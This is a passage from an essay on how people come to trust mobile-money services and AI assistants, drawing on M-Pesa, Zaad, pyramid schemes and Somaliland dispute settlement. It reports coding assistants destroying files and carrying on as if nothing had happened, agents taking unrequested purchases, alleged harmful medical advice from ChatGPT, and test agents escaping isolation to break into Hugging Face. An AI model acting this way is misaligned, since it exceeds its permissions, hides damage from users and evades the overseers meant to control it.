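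Advice fits the scheme badly. An answer changes nothing in any computer system, so it would presumably count as having no effect. But a farmer who sprays the wrong chemical because of it can't undo the spraying. If the provider later finds the error, it can only warn everyone who got that answer and hope they haven't acted on it yet.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that assistants can use. They put 333 in the "no effect" class and 115 of the remaining 203 in the "irreversible" class. These draft judgements, made with an AI system's help, are unreliable. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, again with AI suggestions, only 75 ratings stayed the same and 67 moved to a more serious class. Someone deploying an assistant shouldn't assume that a tool's effects can be undone because they are labelled reversible.

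Even a working undo command can do harm. In one test, an assistant edited a file and then a colleague edited it too. In all eight trials, restoring the saved copy removed the assistant's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. A more careful method compared the versions and removed only the assistant's edit, as long as the colleague had worked on a different paragraph. If both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the decision to a person. Recovery also depended on the browser and the type of text field. Users who closed a tab by mistake could recover text from an ordinary form in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text from editors with formatting.

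*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of programming assistants misusing people's files. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable, 29% took a lot of work to repair and 31% were easy to fix. Public reports exaggerate the danger, because few people write about a file they restored in a minute. Even so, it is worrying that in 68% of the cases where the assistants' reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

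Zhong and colleagues then built a file system that holds an assistant's changes in a separate area until the user accepts them. They gave assistants 11 tasks with hidden, destructive side effects. In 8 of them, the assistant noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3, the assistant thought the damage was part of the job, but it still hadn't reached the user's real files. The system can't undo a leak, so it requires permission before the assistant reads sensitive files.

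*Always-On Agents* (2026) surveys 435 works on assistants that keep a memory and run for long periods. Only 27 of those works include any way to roll back an action, and even fewer can reverse effects on the outside world, such as payments.

### Approving without reading

When an assistant can't undo an action, it usually asks the user first. This is like Hakikisha's yes-or-no question, but it seems to work much less well.

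Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of the programming assistant's requests for permission. Most commands are safe, so an attentive user would also approve nearly all of them, and the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had a research company recruit 1,053 professional testers and replace one request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% for dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% for those shown after 50 or more requests.

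If the testers approved ordinary commands at the 97% rate of real users, they approved dangerous ones only about 11 percentage points less often. That is a small difference for a safeguard meant to catch dangerous commands. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because the testers worked in a practice environment where none of their own files were at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for an automatic check, which it was about to turn on by default and which blocked 89% of the same commands.

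Smaller studies support this. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 users said they read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of people who work in software, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or a deadline rather than growing trust. An assistant that learns from its user's past approvals could therefore mistake tiredness or time pressure for trust and start asking for permission less often.

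M-Pesa's question probably works better because the customer already knows whom she wants to pay, so a wrong name stands out. When an assistant asks to run a program called "setup.py", an example from Zhong and colleagues, the user can't check the request against what she wanted, because the program could do almost anything. But when Claude Code presents a plan in ordinary language, users reject 39% of the plans. Many of these rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans.

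Whoever deploys an assistant in a clinic could have it ask "Send Amina's test results to Dr Warsame?" instead of "Allow message?" *Let the Agent Do It?* also suggests that the request show whether the user could recover from the action. If that information is accurate, it would help people save their attention for the requests that need it.

### Permission given once

Another way to cut down on questions is to ask only once. M-Pesa's Ratiba service lets a customer set up a standing order. She chooses the amount, frequency and recipient and enters her PIN. The payments then go out without any prompt until she cancels or pauses the order.

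In January 2026 customers complained that Kenya's national health insurer was taking money from their accounts without asking for a PIN. Safaricom explained that these customers had standing orders. TechCabal's *Safaricom clarifies automatic M-PESA deductions for Kenya’s health levy* reports that two users couldn't remember setting one up and two others had approved one during registration and then forgotten. The system may have done what they had authorised, but they still thought it might be theft. A text a day before each payment, with the recipient's name and a way to stop it, would have reminded them without asking for the PIN again.

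An assistant's "always allow" button is a much looser kind of standing order. Ratiba fixes how much money can go to whom, whereas one request that Zhong and colleagues reproduce let the user choose not to be asked again about a command that can rewrite text in any file. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 of the 16 users said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of the requests. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code's users had either told it to stop asking about at least one kind of command or turned the requests off entirely. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that such choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the assistant may do.

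Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people supervise an AI assistant better if they set their own rules in plain language beforehand. The 113 participants, all Americans who didn't work in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. It took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group approved every action by hand. A second group decided only on the actions that an automatic check passed to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

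| Group | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 18.0 | 60% |
| Automatic check | 10.0 | 54% |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who set standing rules were the worst protected, but the permissions in those rules caused little of the harm. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 15 ran automatically and people approved the other 133 by hand. When the assistant asked them about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that was asked about every action.

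It isn't clear why they were so much more willing. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the risk. The groups also weren't fully random, because Yan recruited some of the standing-rules group later to even up the numbers. The money and messages were imaginary, and some people may have thought travel insurance was a good idea even though nobody had asked for it.

All three groups felt about equally in control of their assistant, so a provider could not have learned which design protected users by asking them how in control they felt.

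### Does undo make people delegate more?

Letting users undo an assistant's mistakes probably makes them trust it more, but the evidence is indirect. In Pochampally, An and Chen's *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 computer science students used OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that can edit files and send email, for five everyday tasks. They rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the assistant and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

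Students trusted the assistant least when it emailed a professor (3.10), and this was by far the task where they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). When it checked which version of an assignment to hand in, trust was 3.80 and the wish to be asked first was 2.40, although a mistake there could have had worse consequences. The students could look at the chosen file before submitting it, but the assistant sent the email without showing it to them. One student who had told it to send the email still thought it should have stopped for a review.

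This suggests that people hand over more when they can still step in. But nobody in the study had an undo button, and the two tasks differed in other ways. An email reaches another person, who may think less of the sender, and Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this social risk from the effect of irreversibility.

Experience makes users more willing to let an assistant work without approvals, as people expect undo to do. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study, writes that new users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users do so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupt it more when something looks wrong. They may have learned when to watch or grown tired of approval requests. Better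 models could also explain some of the change.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that the ability to reverse an assistant's actions could give users less reason to monitor it. Whether that is a problem depends on how well the undo works. A check pays when its cost *c* is below the expected loss *pL*. If undo recovers a share *u* of that loss, the check pays only when

*c* < *p*(1 − *u*)*L*

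A shopkeeper has an AI assistant pay her suppliers $30 at a time. One payment in 100 goes wrong, and checking each one takes 10 cents' worth of her time. Without undo, she can expect to lose 30 cents per unchecked payment, so she checks. If undo recovers 80% of the money, the expected loss falls to 6 cents, and she can stop checking. More wrong payments go out, but she is 4 cents better off per payment on average.

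Now suppose she believes undo recovers 80% when it recovers only 40%. She stops checking and loses 18 cents per payment, whereas checking would have cost 10 cents, so she would have been better off without undo. The calculation also leaves out harm to other people, such as a stranger whose account is frozen or a colleague who loses an afternoon's work.

### What undone mistakes can teach

An undo feature mainly limits losses. A customer who gets her $10 back has learned little about whether her next payment will go to the right person. Good and bad assistants can have the same undo button, so advertising that users can reverse anything will raise trust in both. M-Pesa's name check, by contrast, lets customers reject a wrong payment and accept a right one.

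Reversals leave a record that someone deploying an assistant can learn from. If a clinic's staff undo 2 of every 100 appointments the assistant books but 15 of every 100 supply orders it places, they know to check the orders more closely. Being able to undo mistakes also lets them try the assistant on real work at little risk.

The record contains only the mistakes that somebody noticed. In the cases collected by Zhong and colleagues where the user's awareness was known, 83% of users saw the damage at once, 10% found it later and 8% were still unaware of it. People who never notice the damage don't report it, so the true share of unaware users is probably higher. If staff undo very little, either the assistant is doing well or nobody is checking its work. The clinic has to review a random sample of that work to find out which.

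The clinic should also test the undo function. Someone can have the assistant make a deliberate mistake in a copy of the appointment book, let a colleague add a few real bookings, and then press undo. The mistake should disappear and the colleague's bookings should remain. Messages and payments need a different safeguard, because the clinic can't count on getting them back. The assistant can draft them, with the recipient's name at the top, for a member of staff to send.

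## Using other people's adoption as evidence

People who can't easily test a service often go by whether others use it. If a shopkeeper hears that everyone uses Zaad, that may be a good reason to join. Zaad may be more useful to her because her customers use it, and their experience may show that it works. She may also just not want to be the odd one out. Only the customers' experience is evidence that her money will be safe, and even that can mislead her.

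### How M-Pesa and Zaad grew

A service has a network effect when it becomes more useful as more people join. Ten people on a payment network form 45 pairs who can pay each other, and 20 people form 190. Most users care about only a few of those pairs. Bjorkegren's *The Adoption of Network Goods*, a study of mobile phones in Rwanda, measures how much each contact was worth to subscribers from their calls, since they paid for each one.

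Network effects work against a new payment service, because its first users have almost nobody to pay. Shops and customers also see little point in joining before the other group does. Safaricom tried to get through this stage quickly. Mas and Radcliffe report that it tested M-Pesa on fewer than 500 customers and then launched in every district headquarters in the country at once. Customers and shop agents made frequent mistakes, and in the first months it could take days to reach customer service. But M-Pesa passed its first-year target of about a million customers.

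The early advertisements showed well-off city people sending money home, which kept M-Pesa from looking like a product for the poor. Its early users were better off than non-users. In the 2008 survey, 72% of them had a bank account, compared with 36% of non-users. Their choice was fairly good evidence that M-Pesa was convenient, since they had alternatives. It was weaker evidence that M-Pesa was safe, because they could better afford to lose a small balance.

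Safaricom charged roughly three times as much to send money to people without an account, which also gave customers a reason to recruit their relatives. Even after the recipient's withdrawal fee, registering saved a family about 47 cents on each small transfer, whether or not they thought Safaricom was honest.

Two months before launching Zaad, Telesom started paying all 1,430 of its employees entirely through the service, according to Pénicaud and McGrath. That gave merchants a group of relatively well-paid customers with electronic money to spend, and 170 merchants had agreed to accept it by launch day. Telesom then persuaded other large employers to use Zaad. Amoud University eventually accepted tuition fees from its 3,000 students only through Zaad and made its suppliers take payment that way too. The larger suppliers made their own suppliers switch, so those at the end of the chain had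 learned only that a bigger customer insisted on Zaad.

Zaad was free, so people could join easily, but their joining was weaker evidence of what they thought of it. People who keep paying for a service presumably find it worth the price, but they may hardly have thought about one they use for free. Zaad's growth sped up sharply in April 2010, when Telesom's marketing was reaching villages and aid organisations were using Zaad to pay people affected by a drought. Many of the new users may have joined to collect aid.

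A businessman told Stremlau and Osman in 2014 that he felt pressured to use Zaad because almost everybody else did. He worried that he would lose business and seem backward if he stayed out. "We can't afford the cost of leaving the network despite its potential risks," he said. He was describing a network effect and some pressure to conform. Nothing in his account suggests that other people's use had convinced him that Zaad was safe, so his own use is not evidence that he trusted it.

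### Learning from friends in Uganda and Rwanda

People can also learn what a service is like from others who use it. In *Social network effects on mobile money adoption in Uganda*, Murendo, Wollni and colleagues analysed interviews with 477 rural households from late 2013. They matched each household at random with five others and asked whether it knew them and talked with them about mobile money. Each additional user with whom a household discussed mobile money raised its own odds of using it by 77%. That would raise a 50% chance of using it to 64%.

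It is hard to tell whether the conversations or the adoption came first. The researchers picked the matches, but the households chose whom to talk to about mobile money, and people who already use it have more reason to bring it up. Only about 16% of households had discussed it with any of the matched users. The link was clear among better-off households but not among the poorest 40%, who knew fewer users to ask. *Mobile Money Technology Adoption in Uganda*, which draws on a national survey from the same year, also finds that people are more likely to adopt mobile money if their family and friends have, even after allowing for differences between neighbourhoods. This correlation doesn't show whether friends taught people about mobile money or made it more useful by giving them someone to pay.

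In September 2006, Rwanda's dominant phone company introduced a free service for sending airtime from one phone to another. In *Adoption with Social Learning and Network Externalities*, Fafchamps, Soderbom and vanden Boogaart (2016) used the phone records of 5,000 randomly chosen subscribers, up to mid-2008, to test whether friends' use matters because it teaches people about the service or because it makes the service more useful. They reasoned that someone who has sent airtime once knows how the service works, so friends' use should stop mattering after that first transfer if its effect comes from teaching, and go on mattering if it comes from usefulness.

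In an earlier version of a study by Fafchamps, Söderbom and van den Boogart (2022), each additional contact who had started sending airtime raised a subscriber's chance of making a first transfer the following week by about half a percentage point. After the first transfer, the effect turned slightly negative in that version, while the published version reports no correlation. Both versions suggest that people had been learning from their contacts.

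People learned more from their contacts than that the service existed. Among those who had received airtime, and so already knew about the service, each additional contact still raised the chance of sending some for the first time by 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.51 for people who had never received any.

This doesn't show that network effects were weak in mobile money. Rwandan subscribers could receive airtime without registering, so a new user could send it to other people on the network, whereas M-Pesa deliberately made it expensive to pay unregistered people. The phone records also can't show what people told one another. A subscriber may have heard from a friend that transfers always arrived, or just noticed that friends were sending them.

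### How a crowd settles on the wrong choice

Copying other people is sensible if they know something you don't, but they may have been copying too. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this can lead to an informational cascade, which begins when people do best to follow those who chose before them and ignore their own evidence.

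Suppose people decide one after another whether to join a payment service that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each has some private evidence, such as a conversation with a shop agent, that is right 70% of the time. Everyone can see what earlier people chose but not why. The service is in fact good.

Ann goes first and follows her own evidence, so she joins 70% of the time. If she joins, Ben can tell that her evidence was favourable. He joins if his is favourable too. If his is unfavourable, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. When Ann has joined, Ben joins 85% of the time, so both join in 59.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.85). By the same reasoning, both refuse in 19.5% of cases (0.3 × 0.65).

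Carol has seen Ann and Ben join. Even if her own evidence is unfavourable, there is still a 57% chance that the service is good, so she joins. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her evidence. Everyone after her is in the same position and also joins, so even a million more users would add no evidence. If Ann and Ben had both refused, everyone after them would have refused too. If one had joined and the other had refused, their choices would have cancelled out and Carol would have relied on her own evidence.

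The crowd settles on the right choice with a probability of 0.595 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), which is 75.3%. In general, if each person's evidence is right with probability *p*,

P(right) = *p*(*p* + 1) ÷ 2(1 − *p* + *p*²)

About a quarter of crowds end up wrong, even though everyone in them behaves sensibly. A person who ignored the crowd would be right 70% of the time, and watching a crowd of any size improves her chances by only about 5 percentage points. If 25 people instead shared their evidence and went with the majority, they would be right about 98% of the time.

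The figure of a quarter depends partly on the coin. If people in Ben's position followed their own evidence instead, their choices would reveal more, and the crowd would be right 84% of the time. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of later research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) describe a similar case, in which one overconfident person helps everyone who comes after. Some people in laboratory experiments also stick to their own evidence when the theory predicts they will copy others, so real cascades are less stable than this one.

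The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model in 1992. In his version, people look for a single right answer within a range, and a near miss is worth nothing. An early person's answer may be pure noise, but people copy it because copying it exactly has some chance of success, while adjusting it slightly has almost none.

Copying can have serious effects. The 2021 survey cites a study in which patients turned down good kidneys for transplant because earlier patients in the queue had turned them down. It also cites field experiments in which professional traders in Chicago followed other people's wrong choices instead of relying on their own information.

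Cascades are fragile, though, because they rest on so little evidence. In the example, a single unfavourable public report, no more reliable than Ann's evidence, would make the next person consult her own evidence again. Network effects are much harder to break. The businessman in Somaliland already knew about Zaad's risks, and he stayed because his customers did.

### Kenya's pyramid schemes

In 2007, while Kenyans were hearing about M-Pesa from friends, many were also hearing about investments that promised high returns very quickly. Many of these were pyramid schemes. The Central Bank of Kenya explains that returns in such schemes depend on each recruit bringing in more people.

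A government task force later listed 271 schemes, according to CGAP's *Who Is Targeted?*. One of them, DECI, took in 2.4 billion shillings (about $28 million) from 93,485 people. Nation's *How the masterminds of pyramid schemes duped thousands* gives the task force's totals as 148,784 investors and more than 8 billion shillings. The true numbers may be higher, because the task force ran out of time and money. Okwiri's *How Kenyans lost Sh10bn through shadowy investments* (2026) gives similar totals.

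Nation's *Abandoned by State, defeat in court* gives very different figures, with at least 39,000 people losing more than 34 billion shillings, which would average about 870,000 shillings each. That average is hard to reconcile with a 2010 survey, reported by CGAP, in which the most common losses were between about 3,000 and 10,000 shillings.

People often heard about the schemes from someone they trusted. In group discussions in Kenya and Tanzania, participants named friends, relatives and religious leaders. Nation's *Big names linked to Sh34b pyramid cons* mentions a pastor from Embu who quit his job in Nairobi to open a branch of one scheme. ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, describes how fraudsters also used early investors to sell to the investors' friends and family.

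Many of these recommendations were probably sincere, because a pyramid scheme does pay its early investors. Suppose a scheme promises to double people's money in a month. In the first month, 100 people put in $10 each. To pay them $20 each, the scheme needs 200 new investors in the second month, then 400 in the third, and 102,400 in the eleventh. If it collapses then, 102,300 people have doubled their money and 102,400 have lost everything. Until the collapse, every investor who was due a payment had received it, so anyone who asked around would have found only satisfied customers.

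In practice more people lose, because some of the winners put their money back in. In the 2010 survey, 44% of respondents had been offered an investment like this, and 18% of those had accepted. About 82% of those investors lost money, and the rest said they had made some.

Samuel Karanja, a Nairobi businessman, told Nation that he put 320,000 shillings into a scheme called Clip and 215,000 into three others, using a bank loan. He received one payment of 32,000 shillings from Clip before it collapsed. If a friend had asked him about Clip just after that payment, he could have truthfully said that it had paid him, and the friend would have been badly misled about the risk.

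M-Pesa's customers told similar stories, but theirs were good evidence that the system could move money. A transfer that reached a customer's mother had gone through the same system as a thousand others. When a pyramid scheme paid an investor, it showed only that new investors were still arriving. Popularity therefore made M-Pesa more useful, while it brought the pyramid schemes closer to running out of recruits. Friends' enthusiasm could not help anyone tell M-Pesa from a pyramid scheme, and it was not evidence about M-Pesa's reserves either.

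News of bad experiences also spread less easily than news of good ones. Only 38% of the people in the survey who lost money had complained to anyone. Another 40% thought complaining would do no good, and 22% didn't know whom to complain to. Some people in the discussion groups were too ashamed to talk about their losses. The central bank published two warnings during the boom, but by then the schemes had spread widely.

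Later schemes have claimed to use newer technology. ENACT (2024) reported that frauds posing as cryptocurrency trading were multiplying in Nigeria, where the investment law in force at the time did not explicitly ban Ponzi schemes. CBEX, which collapsed there in April 2025, was sold as trading by AI. That claim would have been hard for a customer to check, because she couldn't tell whether a rising balance on her screen was a trading profit or a number somebody had typed in, and a friend who had withdrawn money could tell her only that withdrawals still worked.

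### Popularity doesn't make an answer true

An AI assistant gains much less from popularity than a payment network does. A farmer who wants to pay a supplier through Zaad needs the supplier to have an account. If she asks an assistant how much pesticide to use, the number of other farmers who have asked doesn't by itself make the answer right. Popularity may help her indirectly, because more users bring in money to improve the assistant and more neighbours can show her how to use it. But she would have to check its answers to know whether they had improved.

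The number of users can still influence which assistant people choose, as it does with other products. The 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues cites a study of free programs on the website CNET, where downloads fell steeply with popularity rank. The study's evidence pointed to cascades rather than several other explanations. In another experiment, researchers ran several separate online music markets where people could see which songs earlier visitors had downloaded. A song's rank in one market was a very poor guide to its rank in another. If quality had decided the rankings, they should have been much more alike. An app store that ranks assistants by downloads could similarly turn a small early lead into a large one quite easily.

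An employer can also make an assistant look popular by requiring staff to use it, much as Amoud University did with Zaad. If a health ministry requires 5,000 nurses to use an assistant, the number of users reflects the ministry's authority and would be just as high if the assistant were bad. A nurse in the next district who hears that 5,000 colleagues use it may assume they all think well of it.

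User ratings are more informative, but mainly for answers that users can check themselves, such as code they can run. On other subjects, an assistant may earn high ratings just by sounding sure, as confident advice did in the logic puzzle experiment.

Surveys comparing trust in AI between countries need similar caution. Suppose 70% of people in one country and 40% in another say they trust AI. Assistants may work better in the first country's language, the country may have so few doctors that people have nobody else to ask, or people there may just hear more enthusiasm from their neighbours. Researchers would have to test the assistants on local questions in both countries to find out which level of trust better matches how reliable the assistants are.

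### Five opinions from one model

People often check an answer they doubt by asking around. This works less well when everyone they ask has consulted the same assistant. Suppose a farmer asks five neighbours a yes-or-no question, and each relies on a source that is right 80% of the time.

| Where the neighbours got their answers | Chance that most of them are wrong | Chance that they are right if all five agree |
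|---|---|---|
| Five unrelated sources | 6% | 99.9% |
| One assistant that gives everyone the same answer | 20% | 80% |

If the farmer hears five people agree and they used unrelated sources, she can be almost certain they are right. But if they all asked the same assistant, she has heard one opinion five times and has no reason to be surer than she was after the first.

Most real cases fall in between, because an assistant can answer the same question differently on different days and people add some knowledge of their own. Statisticians have a rule for how much overlapping opinions are worth. If *n* people's errors have a correlation of *r*, averaging their estimates is as accurate as averaging those of

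*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, 100 people are worth about 3.3 independent ones, and no number of additional people can raise that above 3.4. It would help much more to find one person who learned about the subject some other way.

People can't always tell when two opinions share a source. Penda Health's clinical tool and the business adviser that researchers tested in Kenya looked nothing alike, but both used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. A user who gets the same answer from two apps should find out which models the apps run on before treating the second answer as confirmation.

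### Experience worth sharing

Cascades form because people see one another's choices but not the evidence behind them. In the 1992 model, people who can see everyone's evidence eventually settle on the right choice. For an AI assistant, that evidence would be a question, the assistant's answer, and what a competent person found when they checked the answer. A clinic manager would learn more from hearing that a nearby clinic checked 40 of the assistant's answers about malaria and found 31 right than from hearing that 40,000 clinics use it.

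Published failures are especially useful because people who have been let down often keep quiet. If a clinic reports that an assistant confused two drugs with similar names, other clinics know which answers to check and can match their trust more closely to the assistant's reliability. The report should include the exact question and the model version, because the provider may have since replaced that model.

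A list of failures should state how many answers people checked. Suppose clinics have reported 60 errors in 3,000 checked answers from one assistant and 6 errors in 60 checked answers from another. The first has ten times as many errors, but its error rate is 2%, compared with 10% for the second. Popular assistants will nearly always have longer lists of failures. Someone other than the provider should also choose the answers at random, and anyone collecting users' experiences should include people who have stopped using the assistant, because current users may not have run into its problems yet.

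Publishing a little evidence too early can backfire. In the example with Ann and Ben, suppose a reviewer publishes a verdict before anyone has decided, and the reviewer is right just over 70% of the time. The verdict is slightly more reliable than any one person's evidence, so everybody follows it and nobody reveals their own evidence. The crowd is then right about 70% of the time, compared with 75% without the review. A much more accurate review would have helped.

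The same can happen in a clinic if the director praises an assistant before the staff have tried it. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges on the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from simply following the senior ones. A clinic could have each nurse test the assistant alone on questions with known answers and write down the results. The nurses and the director would then discuss the results, with the most junior nurse speaking first and the director last.

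## Settling disputes when courts are weak

The Zaad customer who never left more than $500 in his account couldn't think of anyone to sue if the money disappeared. He was probably right if Telesom itself took it, but many disputes were between customers, and Somalilanders had several places to take those.

### From the company to the elders

People with a dispute usually went to Telesom first. Stremlau and Osman, who interviewed company managers, customers, judges and elders, describe three common complaints: fraud or theft, payments to the wrong number, and arguments over whether somebody had paid or how much. Managers could generally settle an argument about a payment by showing both people the company's record of it. They could also block an account or freeze the money in it, as they did with mistaken transfers.

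Because Telesom also ran the phone network, it knew who owned an account and whom that person called. It could therefore track down suspects better than the police could. In one case, customers complained that they had paid a man for religious counselling by phone and never received it. The police later arrested him for fraud.

Telesom couldn't punish anyone, and its records covered only payments. Traders in Somaliland rarely issue receipts, so the company could confirm that a customer had paid for flour but not that the flour had arrived. It sent cases it couldn't settle to the police and courts or to traditional and religious leaders.

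Many people thought the police and courts were corrupt, and a court case could easily cost more than the payment in dispute. They could instead take disputes to sharia courts or clan elders. Elders apply xeer, an uncodified customary law based on agreements between clans. When they reach a settlement, they sign it at a notary's office and submit it to the state court, which enforces it.

### Muna's $195

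People didn't always go through these stages in order. Muna, a widow in the border city of Borama, tried relatives first, then an elder, and ended up with the police almost by accident.

In January 2014 Abdi, who had been in business with Muna's brother, kept phoning her from Hargeysa to say that she could make a good profit reselling cheap flour. Muna and a neighbour raised $195, with $160 for 20 sacks and $35 for transport, and Muna sent it to him through Zaad. The flour never came, and Abdi switched off his phone.

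Two weeks later Muna went to Abdi's house, where he denied that she had sent him anything. Her neighbour wanted back the $50 she had put in, so Abdi's brother paid it. After several more months Muna turned to Jama Farah, an elder of the sub-clan she and Abdi both belonged to. Abdi now said the money had been meant for their failing business. Jama told Abdi he was accountable for it because it had gone to his Zaad account, but couldn't make him pay and gave up.

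Abdi then told Muna to come and collect her money. When she found him in a teashop in Hargeysa, he tried to escape, and she shouted until policemen in the street caught him. A prosecutor charged him with fraud. Jama returned to the case and offered to help Abdi raise the money, knowing that Abdi owned livestock, but Abdi insisted on defending himself in court. So Jama collected $110 from clan members who could afford it and asked Muna to forgive the remaining $35, which she did. Jama was so frustrated with Abdi that he left him in prison even after the settlement. The court required Jama and Muna to sign an agreement before it would release Abdi.

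Muna and her neighbour got back $160, or 82% of what they had lost, before counting Muna's trips to Hargeysa. Abdi doesn't seem to have paid any of it.

Jama was applying maslaha, the principle that people should settle disputes quickly and peacefully. The creditor forgives part of the debt and the debtor pays the rest. If he doesn't pay, his closest elder has to find the money or persuade the creditor to forgive the debt. Somaliland's civil code calls for full compensation, but courts have trouble enforcing it. According to a Somali proverb, a man robbed of his camels can take whatever share he is offered or go home with nothing. Jama said elders might ask a creditor to forgive about a third, so Muna did better than usual.

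Elders accept this unfairness to prevent revenge, which could cost far more than $35. Jama also argued that the courts would have been slow and open to bribery, and said cases from the end of the civil war were still going on.

### Whom the elders help

The system gave Muna most of her money within the year, which the courts probably wouldn't have done, and it could turn to Abdi's relatives when he refused to pay. Customers also said they trusted Telesom partly because it dealt with problems efficiently. But most of the customers interviewed had business accounts as well as personal ones, so Telesom had particular reason to keep them happy.

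Stremlau and Osman found that elders intervened most vigorously for people who were wealthy, had powerful relatives or knew the elders personally. People without such connections were more likely to face the police and courts alone, and to go to prison or pay a fine. Xeer also tends to favour men and stronger clans. Muna was not rich, but she shared an elder with the man who had cheated her, whereas a woman from a weaker clan might have recovered nothing.

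Abdi had grounds for complaint too. Jama decided Abdi was guilty largely because he already knew him as a serial offender, and Abdi never got the trial he asked for. Jama could have treated an honest man with a bad reputation the same way.

Elders also try to settle disputes between relatives in private, which spares families embarrassment but also protects cheats. Muna evidently didn't know about Abdi's earlier offences, though Jama did. If people had talked about them openly, she might not have sent Abdi the $195.

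Telesom's own powers had even fewer limits. It could look into accounts, freeze them and move money out of them without telling the customer. No outside body reviewed what it did, so only the risk to its reputation held it back. One customer feared that staff might pass on information or take money without anyone noticing.

### The Dahabshiil leak

A leak at Telesom's rival Dahabshiil suggests that this risk may be a weak restraint. In July 2012 hackers attacked the remittance company and published customers' accounts online. People could see how much money their relatives and neighbours had, which caused tension in families and communities. Customers were nervous, but they did not leave in large numbers. Stremlau and Osman explain that customers had few alternatives and that many saw such trouble as part of doing business in the region.

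In principle, a customer could have left Dahabshiil for another remittance company. Iazzolino lists 16 others operating in Somaliland a few years later. But few could have matched Dahabshiil's claimed 5,000 agents in 144 countries, and a customer had no way of knowing whether a smaller company kept its data any safer. Switching also wouldn't have made her balance secret again.

The reputation bond is weak when customers stay with a company that has harmed them. If a leak drives away 1% of customers, the company has little financial reason to spend more than 1% of its future profits on preventing another, however much the other 99% suffer. Dahabshiil's customers stayed, but they might well have left if their remittances had stopped arriving. This suggests that reputation protects the service people came for much better than it protects their privacy.

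AI assistant providers hold records that can reveal more than a bank balance, since people ask assistants about their illnesses and marriages. A user who depends on an assistant for her work may put up with a leak, particularly if she expects its rivals to be no more careful.

### Suing the provider

Telesom had little reason to favour either Muna or Abdi. But a user who is harmed by an AI assistant's answer has a dispute with the provider itself, so if she writes to its support desk, the company judges its own case. It can refund her subscription or correct a fault, but admitting that an answer injured her could help her sue. An app store can refund a purchase or remove an app, but it isn't equipped to decide whether medical advice was negligent. Ombudsmen usually cover public bodies or particular industries. Kenya's ombudsman could perhaps hear a complaint about a ministry's assistant,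 but probably not one about ChatGPT.

That leaves the courts. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), written by his lawyers, he began using ChatGPT in 2024 for everyday questions and gradually came to rely on it for medical advice. One answer in October 2024 recommended seeing a doctor, but such recommendations became rarer as the conversations got longer. His lawyers allege that in mid-2025 ChatGPT told him his dizzy spells wouldn't be serious until he had had at least 8 to 10 more, and advised him to stay in his recliner. A couple of weeks later, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors said his immobility had probably caused the clots.

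Winters is seeking damages, and Quartz (2026) reports that he has also asked the court to suspend ChatGPT Health, which encourages people to upload their medical records. OpenAI has responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* quotes the company's usage policies, which bar people from using ChatGPT for medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. A jury may be hard to persuade that users should have known this when the company also offers them a health service.

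States can sue too, without waiting for an injured person to find a lawyer. In June 2026, Florida's attorney general announced what he called the first state-led suit against OpenAI, according to PBS. By November at least eight states were suing over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults, as Boone reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

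California's suit, filed on 16 November, concerns an incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and wants a judge to order changes. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

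The size of the fines would depend on how a court counted violations. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. The state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted one violation by each defendant for each of a million misled users, they would total $5 billion. The state is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations.

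### Complaining from Nairobi or Hargeysa

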